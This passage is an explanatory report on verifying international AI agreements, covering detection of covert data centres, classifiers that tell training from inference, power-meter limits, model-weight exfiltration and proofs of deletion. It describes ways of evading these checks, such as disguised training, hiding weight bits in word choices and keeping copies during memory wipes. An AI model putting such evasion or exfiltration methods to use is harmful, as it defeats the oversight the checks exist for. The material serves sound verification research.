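Floor area is a much weaker clue. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, or about 180 H100e, so the site would need about 560 racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, each rack takes up around half a square metre, so together they would cover about 280 square metres, roughly a tennis court. Aisles, pumps and electrical equipment make the total many times larger. The Ajman project, designed for 100 MW, covers 100,000 square metres, or about 14 football pitches, but a builder who wanted a compact site could use much less.

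Construction would also be visible to satellites. Huawei's first building at Horinger was running about 20 months after land clearing began, which left plenty of chances to photograph the work. A project that moves into an existing factory would skip the most visible stages. xAI built the first Colossus this way, reportedly in 122 days.

So a Chinese site of this size built on Huawei chips would be conspicuous. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that one of them has the computing power of 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips, on 221 MW. A site with the same computing power built on smuggled Nvidia chips would need less than half the electricity, which would put it close to the size at which Epoch AI begins to miss sites.

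### Watching without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five methods, including satellites, that need no consent from the suspected state. States call such methods national technical means. For each one, the paper gives a precedent and a way to evade it.

| Method | What it might reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
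| Satellite and aerial images | Construction, cooling equipment, heat | Underground sites, or heat released into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | What happens inside the building | Small teams under tight secrecy |
| Energy monitoring | Large unexplained loads on the grid | A data centre inside a power plant, or other disguised loads |
| Customs data | Unusual imports of chips and components | Chips made at home, or older ones already in the country |
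| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of specialised hardware | Shell companies and false reporting |

The precedents show that governments know how to use these methods, but those precedents come from other fields. Economists, for instance, have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. That comparison works for a whole economy, but a site drawing 290 MW would use about one part in 4,000 of China's electricity, too little to show up in national figures. Local grid data might reveal it, if a foreign intelligence service could get them, but the analyst would then have to rule out a smelter or another heavy user.

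Some of the methods also fail for the same reason. Customs records and bank reports both miss chips that a government makes in its own factories, so detection then depends mostly on satellites and informants. Informants are probably more likely than satellites to reveal a small site, but fewer people know about a smaller project. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, but it is roughly ten times as large as the site in the table.

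### Splitting the site up

The owner could instead spread 100,000 H100e across ten sites. With recent Nvidia chips, each site would draw 10 to 12 MW, about as much as an ordinary commercial data centre, and satellite images would be nearly useless for telling such a site from an ordinary one. Ruling out hidden sites like these is the last of Baker and colleagues' four tasks.

Distance slows training because the chips have to share results at every step. In the usual method, each group of chips calculates how the weights should change based on its own batch of text, and all the groups average their results before taking the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, every site has to send about 2 terabytes per step, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips are working only 6% of the time.

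Sites can spend less time waiting by averaging their results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for many steps between exchanges. If the sites exchange results every 100 steps, the chips in the example compute for 1,000 seconds and wait for 160, so they are busy 86% of the time. However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so some of the work is wasted. Faster links and compressed updates also reduce the waiting.

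Companies have trained both small and large models across separate sites. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread over three continents, using at most 112 H100s at a time. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/170 of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Google trained its much larger Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, but over its own very fast private network. In China, the operators of a research network linking 40 cities say it reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, repeats this claim, which deserves little weight without an independent test.

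AI companies seldom explain how they split their largest training runs across sites, so published examples probably understate what is possible. In 2025 Epoch AI expected companies to keep training mostly at single sites for another two years, because those sites were growing fast enough and links between sites add points of failure. A government trying to hide its training would have a much stronger reason to accept the inconvenience of using several sites.

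Splitting the project also leaves traces. It still needs as many chips and at least as much power, and it now needs ten sets of staff and ten buildings with unusually good connections. In the example above, each site would exchange terabytes with the same partners about every 19 minutes. An intelligence service with access to the cables might notice this regular pattern even if it could not read the data, though cloud companies and video services also move terabytes between cities all day.

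More sites also mean more chances of a mistake. If the other side has an independent 10% chance of recognising each of the ten for what it is, it will recognise at least one about 65% of the time, and the cables from that one lead to the others. But the chances may well not be independent, because the same security service would guard all ten, and if its methods are good enough for one small site they are probably good enough for the rest.

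### How big could a covert project be?

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, describes one called Plan A in which the United States and China agree to hold back progress in algorithms and jointly audit chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, and auditors would trace the others through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies.

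One branch of the scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. Roughly half of the world's computing goes to AI research and development, so the project has about 1/400 of the total and 1/200 of the amount used for that research. The group expects such a project to advance slowly because it sees computing as a main driver of progress. That holds only if better algorithms do not reach the project from outside, and the group worries that they might. The group's supporting research gave a larger median for a secret project, about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of discovery.

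Half a million H100e is still five times the size of the cluster that trained Grok 4 and about four times that of the VNET site. It would need around 425 MW of IT power with recent Nvidia chips, or more than a gigawatt with Huawei's 910C. A government would find it very hard to hide that much compute in one place above ground, so it would probably have to split a project of this size across several sites.

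The 98.5% estimate looks optimistic for a covert government project, which is the case that matters. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought about 3% of the world's supply of AI chips into China by the end of 2025. The Chinese government could probably find most of those chips if it wanted to, but in a covert project it would be hiding chips instead of helping to trace them. American auditors would then be back to comparing factory records with satellite pictures.

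The group thinks the other side would very likely discover a project of 500,000 H100e, and it is very confident that none would remain by 2040. Part of that confidence depends on better lie detectors and on ways to check computing without exposing secrets. Neither is ready, and the group is less sure without them. The chance of discovery also adds up over time. If it were 20% a year, a hypothetical figure, a project that began in 2029 would have a 91% chance of being caught by 2040 but only a 20% chance of being caught in its first year. A training run takes months, so a project could finish one before it was discovered.

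## Can inspectors tell prohibited training from permitted computing?

Locating a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. A government unwilling to risk building a secret site could train a prohibited model at a declared one, on chips it had reported using to answer customers' requests (inference). Most proposed limits restrict training but not inference, partly because businesses and public services may come to depend on inference. Inspectors would therefore need to tell the two apart, preferably without reading the operator's code, which is among its most valuable secrets.

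Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged that software for classifying chips' workloads was ready for use only where the operator cooperates. Ansari found no published study of false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Several experiments have since produced the first figures, including some for operators who try to hide their training.

### What training does that inference does not

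Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. In inference, the chips pass text through the model's weights to produce an output, which is called the forward pass. Training starts the same way but adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to improve the prediction. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as the forward pass alone. The chips then share their results and update the weights.

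| Step | Does inference include it? | Trace in the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Yes | High power use, especially while the model reads a long prompt |
| Backward pass | No | More computing, and more memory in use, because the chip has to keep intermediate results |
| Exchange between chips | Only among the few chips that share one copy of the model | Heavy internal traffic; power drops by about 30% while the chips wait, roughly once a second |
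| Weight update | No | A short, deep dip in power, because the speed of the memory limits the work |

Training a large model requires far more network traffic than running it (inference). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it on groups of 128 chips. Every 6.2 seconds, each group had to send about 810 gigabytes of weight changes and receive as much, which takes 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. In inference, only text has to enter and leave the group. At 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second and 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

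Outsiders cannot see the network traffic from a training run because it stays inside the data centre, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes in a survey of verification methods. The exception is a run that the operator has split across several sites. For a run at a single site, inspectors need access to the building, or at least to its power supply.

### Experiments on one chip or a few

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that recent Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell chip for data centres. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other tasks, including scientific simulations, video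 rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Given 30 seconds of readings from data not used to build it, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and mislabelled about 3% of the non-training work as training.

In 421 of the training runs, the researchers had disguised the training as something else. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and then improved the classifier to recognise them. To estimate how well the classifier would detect disguises that inspectors had not anticipated, they withheld one family of disguises at a time and tested on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2%. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises, whose designers could study the classifier's inner workings. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips. This is encouraging because prohibited runs would be large,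 but no test used more than eight chips.

These results hold only if the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could send invented numbers or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore needs chips with the kind of built-in security that Baker and colleagues propose.

Inspectors could instead bring their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The weight update seemed to be the clearest sign of training.

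They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, though it had not been trained on examples of them. It caught the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, rising to at least 98% after they added a rule that looks for the weight update. They wrote the rule after learning which disguise worked best, so the higher figure may not carry over to new disguises. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

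Both classifiers learned from examples of prohibited work. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that inspectors could instead record what permitted work looks like on the operator's chips and treat any departure from it as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200 GPU. The detector, which learned only from idle time and inference, flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

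This approach is vulnerable while inspectors are making the reference recording. If they leave out a declared task, the detector raises alarms almost continuously while that task runs, so they will soon notice the mistake. But if the operator manages to train a model during the recording, the detector learns to accept training and raises no alarm. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording, repeat it on several days, and sometimes run known training to check that the detector still works. Even this check can fail, since in one of Kimpson's tests a corrupted detector still flagged ordinary training but missed a hidden run. The model in the experiment also had only 168 million weights, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B.

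### How much computing a power meter can miss

A meter on the power feed would be less work than fitting a probe to every chip, and could answer the simpler question of whether the chips did more computing than the operator declared. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show that this method is very imprecise, because the energy needed for an operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, they measured 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even within a single 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others.

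Inspectors who see only the total have to allow for the most energy that honest work could have used. If the declared work actually used less, the difference could have powered something else:

largest hidden work = (uncertainty about the energy of declared work + uncertainty about overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work fills 42% of a chip's capacity. For each operation the chip could perform at full capacity, the uncertainty about the declared work's energy use is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) = 0.46 picojoules. Overheads such as idle power add another 0.13. A hidden operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so hidden work could reach (0.46 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 = 1.16 times the chip's full capacity without the meter detecting it. The result can exceed 1 because the chip handles some number formats twice as fast as the declared one.

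Perhaps no real schedule can reach this upper limit, but the researchers constructed one that hid at least 41% of capacity. The limit falls if inspectors can re-run the declared work and measure how much energy it needs. Combined with the other restrictions the researchers considered, this lowered the limit to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to a site of 100,000 H100e, the hidden computing could still reach 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, more than four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

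The timing of the power use reveals more than the total. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the rhythm that appears when thousands of chips stop about once a second to share results. Because training steps vary in length, they adapted a technique that sonar and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch drifts. In simulations, one meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

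They also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the meter still caught 87% of those runs. In small training experiments, the two versions that worked best needed 93% and 267% more computing to reach the same result.

No one has tested the method at a real data centre, because operators keep detailed power measurements secret. The simulations are also designed around a very large run that uses 90% of the site's peak computing power. The simulated site without such a run still has four small training runs in the background, which share 5%. The researchers therefore set their detector to ignore runs that use about 1% of a site. At a site with 100,000 chips, each of those runs would use more than 1,000 chips.

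### False alarms at a site of 100,000 chips

If inspectors ran Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on every chip at a 100,000-chip site doing only permitted work, 3.06% of the chips would be wrongly flagged in each 30-second window. That is about 3,060 false alarms every 30 seconds, or 8.8 million a day.

Suppose the operator is training a prohibited model on 1,000 of the chips. If it doesn't disguise the training, the classifier flags about 989 of them and about 3,030 of the 99,000 chips doing permitted work, so only about a quarter of the flags are correct. If the operator uses a disguise that the classifier detects 43% of the time, the share of correct flags drops to about one in eight.

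Inspectors could reduce false alarms by waiting until a chip had been flagged several times in a row. If errors were independent, five false flags in succession would occur about once in 37 million tries. But a job that looks like training in one half-minute will probably look like it in the next. This happened when Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from another H200 set-up. One, which had learned from examples of disguised training, detected all three runs in which training shared a chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of prompt-reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt-reading but missed one of the hidden runs. At a site where thousands of chips read prompts all day, the first classifier would be useless without retraining.

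Large training runs need many well-connected chips at once, and inspectors could look for that pattern. A thousand flags in one block are more suspicious than a thousand scattered across the site. But ordinary jobs also occupy blocks of chips, so false positives will cluster too.

Kimpson's own detector had a much lower false alarm rate, but one every 8.8 hours on each chip still comes to about 11,000 an hour across the site. For the whole site to average one false alarm a day, each chip would have to average 274 years between false alarms. An experiment with one chip cannot show whether that is possible.

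A single meter for the site avoids this multiplication. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, it raised three false alarms in 2,000 days, or about one every two years. Real sites may have more false alarms, because some permitted work, including large batches of inference, also has a regular rhythm.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which may have an innocent explanation. That works for a few alarms a week, when the operator can explain each one or let inspectors re-run the job. With thousands an hour, inspectors would have to ignore nearly all of them, and an operator who knew this could risk prohibited training.

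### When the prohibited work is inference

Even a perfect classifier would miss much of the work that improves AI models, because much of it is inference. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts at a task before the chips can update any weights. Speeds that Scher and Thiergart quote for Llama 3.1 405B allow a rough estimate of how much time each step takes. Sixteen chips can read about 5,000 tokens a second but write only about 1,000. Writing 5,000 tokens takes five seconds, and training on them takes about three. If the developer trains on every attempt, inference takes up about 63% of the chips' time. If it trains only on the best quarter, inference takes up 87%.

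A model can write its attempts on different chips from those used to train it, or even in a different country. A classifier at the site where it writes them would correctly identify the work as inference. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data, which is text for training later models. On a power meter, this looks the same as writing text for a paying customer. So does the work of AI agents that do research by writing code and analysing results, apart from any small training experiments they start.

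Classifiers also flag training that an agreement would allow. An agreement that caps only very large runs would let a university train a small image classifier, and Rahman and Tajdari's training examples include work of that kind. Kimpson's detector responds to anything undeclared. It was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared non-AI work, and it flagged a training run that discarded every update as readily as one that kept them.

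The usefulness of classification therefore depends on the wording of the rule. If states ban pre-training above a certain size, the banned activity is close to what these detectors recognise, a long, synchronised job on thousands of chips. The experiments suggest that hiding such a job would be difficult and expensive, although nobody has tried it at full scale. If states ban making models more capable by any means, inspectors also need to know what the outputs were for, which they cannot learn from power readings. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that much of the danger would eventually come from post-training and inference on existing models, and chose large training runs as their test case partly because they were easier to define.

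### Restricting the chips, or checking declared work

Scher and Thiergart discuss ways to verify a training ban without relying as heavily on classifying workloads. Manufacturers could make chips that run models well but train them very inefficiently. Some current chips specialise in inference, but some of these still train models too efficiently, and more suitable ones would take years to develop. The general-purpose chips already installed would still need monitoring. A state could also use inference-only chips to generate synthetic data for a training run elsewhere.

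Limiting the connections between chips could be done much sooner, since it needs only modest changes to existing network equipment. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating developer could cut the traffic needed for training 10,000-fold, from 131 gigabytes per second to 13.1 megabytes per second, by exchanging results 100 times less often and compressing them 100-fold. They propose a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would still slow such training about 100-fold but leave enough room for 85 kilobytes of text per second. Inspectors could check the cabling in person and with cameras, and would not need to see any code.

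The limit would inconvenience honest operators. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a group at that speed would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing an occasional fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours. Images and video might exceed the limit. Better compression could also shrink the margin, and a state that left the agreement could quickly reconnect its chips.

Small runs would still be possible. A group of 128 H100s running at a third of its rated speed for three months would perform about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a thirtieth of the EU threshold. That is far too little to pre-train a leading model but enough for a good deal of post-training on an existing one. Groups could exchange text freely, including text written as training data. Bandwidth limits still look like the best of these options for an agreement that only banned large pre-training runs and had to start soon.

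Baker and colleagues propose re-running samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster, which would tell inspectors more about the work's purpose. Inspectors could take a job that the operator registered as inference and check whether it was answering customers or producing material for reinforcement learning. But the operator would have to let code and model weights into the cluster, and nobody has yet built one that rival governments would accept.

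An operator might also falsify the register. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to make this harder. It would sit on every connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world and compute a fingerprint of everything passing through. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the fingerprints. If it later asked for the data behind one of them, the operator would have to produce exactly what had passed through the cable. The verifier would need to check only a sample. If one record in 1,000 were false, checking 3,200 at random would uncover at least one false record about 96% of the time. The design also uses optical splitters that let the operator see everything sent to the verifier, so neither side has to trust a processor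 made by the other.

The device would not detect a hidden training run, but it would make it hard to get the finished model out of the building. Someone could still carry the model out on a drive, so the scheme also needs guards or cameras. The operator could also use the model on site to answer questions from outside, but the answers would pass through the device. If inspectors re-ran those requests on the declared model, they should get different answers. To be sure that a difference meant cheating, they would have to be able to reproduce honest answers exactly, which is still difficult because the same model can give slightly different outputs on different runs.

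## Can a state prove that it has kept or deleted a model?

Inspectors who re-run a model to check a developer's answers must first be sure which model they are running. An agreement might also require a state to keep a dangerous model at one guarded site or to delete it. All of these requirements concern the model's weights, a file that anyone with access can copy within hours onto a pocket-sized drive. The computer may log the copying, but whoever runs the computer can usually alter the log.

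A government could claim that a particular machine holds the model, that the model has never left a particular site, or that no copy exists anywhere. Inspectors have reasonable ways to test the claim about the machine. For the site, they can limit how fast a model could leak out through the cables. Nobody has a method for showing that no copy exists, and such a method is probably impossible.

### Which model is on this machine?

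A hash is a fingerprint of a file, like those Cankaya and colleagues' device would compute for network traffic. It is typically 32 bytes long whatever the file's size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A state could therefore give the verifier a model's hash without revealing the weights, and inspectors could later compare it with the hash of a file on a machine.

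The operator might have kept the 32-byte hash and deleted the file, so inspectors need evidence that the machine computed the hash. Attestation is meant to provide that evidence. A sealed-off part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, computes the hash of whatever code and weights it loads, and signs the result with a key that the operator cannot read. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this to confirm that the model a state submits for testing is the one it deploys, but they doubt that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) still listed verification protocols based on these features as work to be done. Leading companies also run their models on several makers' chips, and Google's did not yet support the feature when elsiejang1 compared them in *Confidential Computing for AI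 Workloads*, a personal newsletter.

A hash identifies one exact file. A single extra training step produces a model that behaves almost identically but has an entirely different hash. This isn't a problem if the rule is to run only registered models, because running a model with an unknown hash is a violation. But if the rule is to delete a registered model, a state could keep a slightly altered version whose hash matches nothing on the list.

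Inspectors can also identify a model by its output. To choose each token, the software takes the model's score for every possible token, adds a random number generated from a seed, and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore get the same token. But rounding errors can change the result, because they vary with the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that order depends partly on what else the chip is processing. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt on the same model produced 80 different answers.

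Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, worked around this by feeding the finished answer back through the model and checking each token separately, so that one mismatch does not affect the tokens after it. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the researchers compressed the weights from 16 bits each to 4, their method almost always detected the change within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took a few thousand tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the method could not reliably detect a slight change in the randomness setting when the developer and the checker used different types of chip. The main tests covered compression, settings, seeds and simulated bugs, but a government would have more reason to swap in a lightly retrained version, which might be easier or harder to detect.

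Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because a model processes existing text three to five times faster than it generates new text. But the checker needs the weights, so the check would have to run on a cluster that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would remove the need for such a cluster, but they are still far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

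Trials on real hardware have begun. The engineering firm Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test cluster of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to fool, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes.

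### How fast could a model leak out?

A data centre that serves customers has to send data out, and stolen weights could go with it. The time a leak would take is

leak time = size of the model ÷ (outgoing data per day × share that could be stolen weights)

Scher and Thiergart's bandwidth limits were meant to stop training, and allowed for 85 kilobytes of text per second from each group of 128 chips. At that speed, one group would need 136 days to send out a 1-terabyte model. But a site of 100,000 chips has about 780 such groups, which together could send 5.7 terabytes a day and copy out the model in about four hours. A cap low enough to prevent this would also stop most of the site's business, so the verifier has to reduce the share of the traffic that could be stolen weights.

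| Outgoing text per day | Leak time for 1 TB if all of it could be weights | Leak time if at most 0.5% could be |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 10 days | 5.5 years |
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 200 days |
| 5,700 GB | 4 hours | 35 days |

The 0.5% comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that an intruder controls the server and hides the weights in ordinary answers. Where two words would fit equally well, the intruder could use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. A reader would notice nothing, but an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the bits. Re-running the answers with the recorded seed removes most of this freedom, since only about 2% of tokens leave a real choice. If each of those is a choice between two words, the intruder can hide one bit in every 50 tokens. The 0.5% is a more cautious limit,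 measured on a model with 30 billion weights, with fewer than 1% of tokens wrongly flagged. The verifier can check a random sample of answers, as long as the intruder cannot predict which ones.

An intruder could speed this up by stealing a compressed copy. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, which would shorten the theft from 200 days to 50. The compressed model would lose some quality.

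Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that raising an alarm at the first token the 2025 rule classed as dangerous flagged nearly all honest traffic. Their replacement test first estimates how often honest answers contain mismatches, then adds up small amounts of evidence over many answers. It raised no false alarms in their experiments but missed some very slow leaks by an attacker who knew the seeds. They conclude that monitoring can limit this channel but cannot close it, because the server has to answer its users. Alarms are also hard to interpret. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a mismatch may come from cheating, a hardware fault or an error in the checking software, and that a cheater can always blame a malfunction.

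These checks were designed for a company defending its own weights. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logs are honest, the checking server is secure and nobody removes the hardware. Those assumptions may fail under a treaty, where the suspect may own the building. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would supply logs the owner could not falsify. It would also close channels that re-running the text would not detect, by evening out the timing of data packets and overwriting spare header fields with random numbers that both sides generate together. None of these measures address weights carried out on a drive, or copies moved elsewhere before the inspectors arrived.

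### Proving that a memory holds nothing else

Deletion is easiest to prove for a single device. Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010) describes a method for small devices such as sensors. The verifier sends as much random data as the device's memory can hold, and the device sends it all back. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device can return it only if it has overwritten everything else. The proof requires no secret, and the only software on the device that must be trusted is a small program in read-only memory. The method assumes that the verifier knows the size of the memory, that nobody has modified the hardware and that the device gets no outside help.

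Outside help is a serious problem in a data centre, where thousands of machines are connected. A machine could pass the random data to a neighbour, keep the model, and fetch the data back when asked. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), software methods assumed until 2019 that the device was isolated. Newer methods, such as those in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), require the device to return randomly chosen pieces of the data too quickly to have fetched them from a distant helper.

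Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* applies this approach to AI servers. Sending enough random data to fill a whole rack, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over an ordinary data-centre link, so the verifier instead sends a short seed from which the machine calculates the data. A cheat might then keep the model and recalculate each piece on demand. To prevent this, the engineers arranged the data so that rebuilding any missing piece takes at least 65,536 steps of calculation, and allowed about a millisecond for each reply, enough for the processor to do some 41,000 steps. From tests on H200 servers, they estimate that wiping one tray of a Blackwell rack would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Including the disks, it could take more than 24 hours, judging by how slowly a single drive filled up.

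All the connected machines have to be wiped at once, because otherwise the operator could move the model from one to the next. This could take a large site out of service for a day. The operating system and drivers also have to stay in memory, and Amodo Design hopes to get the space they take up below about a gigabyte. If that much remained on each tray, a site of 100,000 H100e, with some 560 racks of 18 trays, could retain up to 10 terabytes, enough for several copies of a leading model. Inspectors would have to check the leftover memory separately, for instance against a reference copy of the software.

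Wiping a machine can also help show that it holds a particular model. Perito and Tsudik noted that a verifier that loads new code onto a freshly wiped device knows that nothing else is there. Inspectors could wipe a server and watch the operator load the registered weights. At that moment, they would know everything on the server without relying on the manufacturer's key.

### Why the proof does not reach other copies

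The random data fills only the memory being tested. An operator who had already copied the weights to a separate drive would pass the test without cheating. To rule this out, inspectors would have to wipe or search every storage device in the country and abroad. Searching would not help much, since an encrypted copy of the weights looks like random noise.

Dismantling a nuclear warhead differs from deleting a model because the warhead contains several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a state can make only in large plants. Inspectors can weigh the material and put it in sealed storage, which leaves the state with less for weapons. The state may have hidden other warheads, but the amount of material it has produced limits how many, and reactor and enrichment records give a rough idea of that amount. Model files have no comparable limit, so a state that destroys 999 copies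 and keeps one loses only the time it takes to copy it again.

Sometimes even an honest state cannot undo the spread of a model. If a developer releases the weights for anyone to download, deleting its own copy does not remove the others, and neither the developer nor its government can control what people do with them. Someone may also have stolen a copy without the owner noticing. Rinberg and colleagues use RAND's five-level security scale, on which only the highest level could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They present their method as a step from the third level, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, to the fourth.

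Many of a model's abilities can survive its deletion, even if nobody copies the file, because a developer can train a second model on its outputs. This is called distillation. The second model has new weights, so comparing hashes won't link it to the first. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet standard, therefore includes repeated, detailed outputs among the things developers may need to protect. Caps on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation, because useful training text takes up far less space than the weights and looks like normal service traffic.

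### What a treaty could ask for

A treaty could reasonably require custody from the start. The state would declare a large training run before it began, register the hash of the finished weights, and keep them at named sites with inspectors at the doors and taps on the cables. Scher and Thiergart favour a similar approach, keeping the weights in one data centre under strong security and close monitoring. The state could then credibly promise that the model would take at least, say, 200 days to leak through the network, a claim inspectors can test. For models that already exist, the verifier could only start counting from the day it arrived.

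For deletion, the parties could agree to a witnessed wipe of every declared machine that had held the model and a signed list of the people who had access to it. They could also make later possession of the model, or of a version derived from it, a violation in itself. These measures would not catch a careful cheat, who might need only one trusted administrator to keep a copy. But the wipe would remove the model from the machines best suited to running it, and inspectors could use the list to identify people to interview and to protect as whistleblowers.

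A hidden copy of a model is of little use without chips to run it. Sixteen chips can run a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and inspectors are unlikely to find so few. But serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies as automated researchers, takes a site that inspectors have some chance of finding. A ban on running a model at scale is therefore easier to check than a ban on possessing it.

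A more ambitious option is to tie the weights to physical hardware. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which proposes secure processors to control what AI chips may do, includes a rule that weights be encrypted so that they run only on specified devices. If the keys never left those devices, destroying the devices would make every encrypted copy useless. Inspectors could count the devices and watch the state destroy them, much as they could with warheads. This would work only if the model had been encrypted from the moment of training and no state could extract a key.

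## Can a developer prove how, and on what data, a model was trained?

Inspectors can use a hash to confirm that a file is the registered model, but not to learn how the developer made it. Many possible rules concern that history, including how much computing the developer used to train the model, whether the training data included prohibited material such as code for cyberattacks, and whether the developer gave the model the required safety training.

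Repeating the whole training run is impractical as a check because it would cost as much as the original, and rounding errors in the chips would make the second run drift from the first. Researchers have therefore proposed that developers keep a detailed record of each run, called a training transcript, so that a verifier can re-run small parts of the training.

### The training transcript

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested transcripts as a basis for agreements between rival states. A transcript contains the code and settings of the run, the training data in the order the chips processed it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Developers of large models already save checkpoints routinely. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned the idea into a protocol:

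1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item of data and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data would change the seed, and the order would no longer match.
2. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the run.
3. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the data, settings and checkpoints, and so cannot alter them later.
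4. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks the starting weights. This stops a developer from starting with a model that it has already trained and reporting only the computing that came afterwards.
5. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment and marks any that look odd.
6. The verifier adds some segments chosen at random and re-runs all of these. Each re-run starts from the checkpoint before the segment and should end very close to the checkpoint after it.

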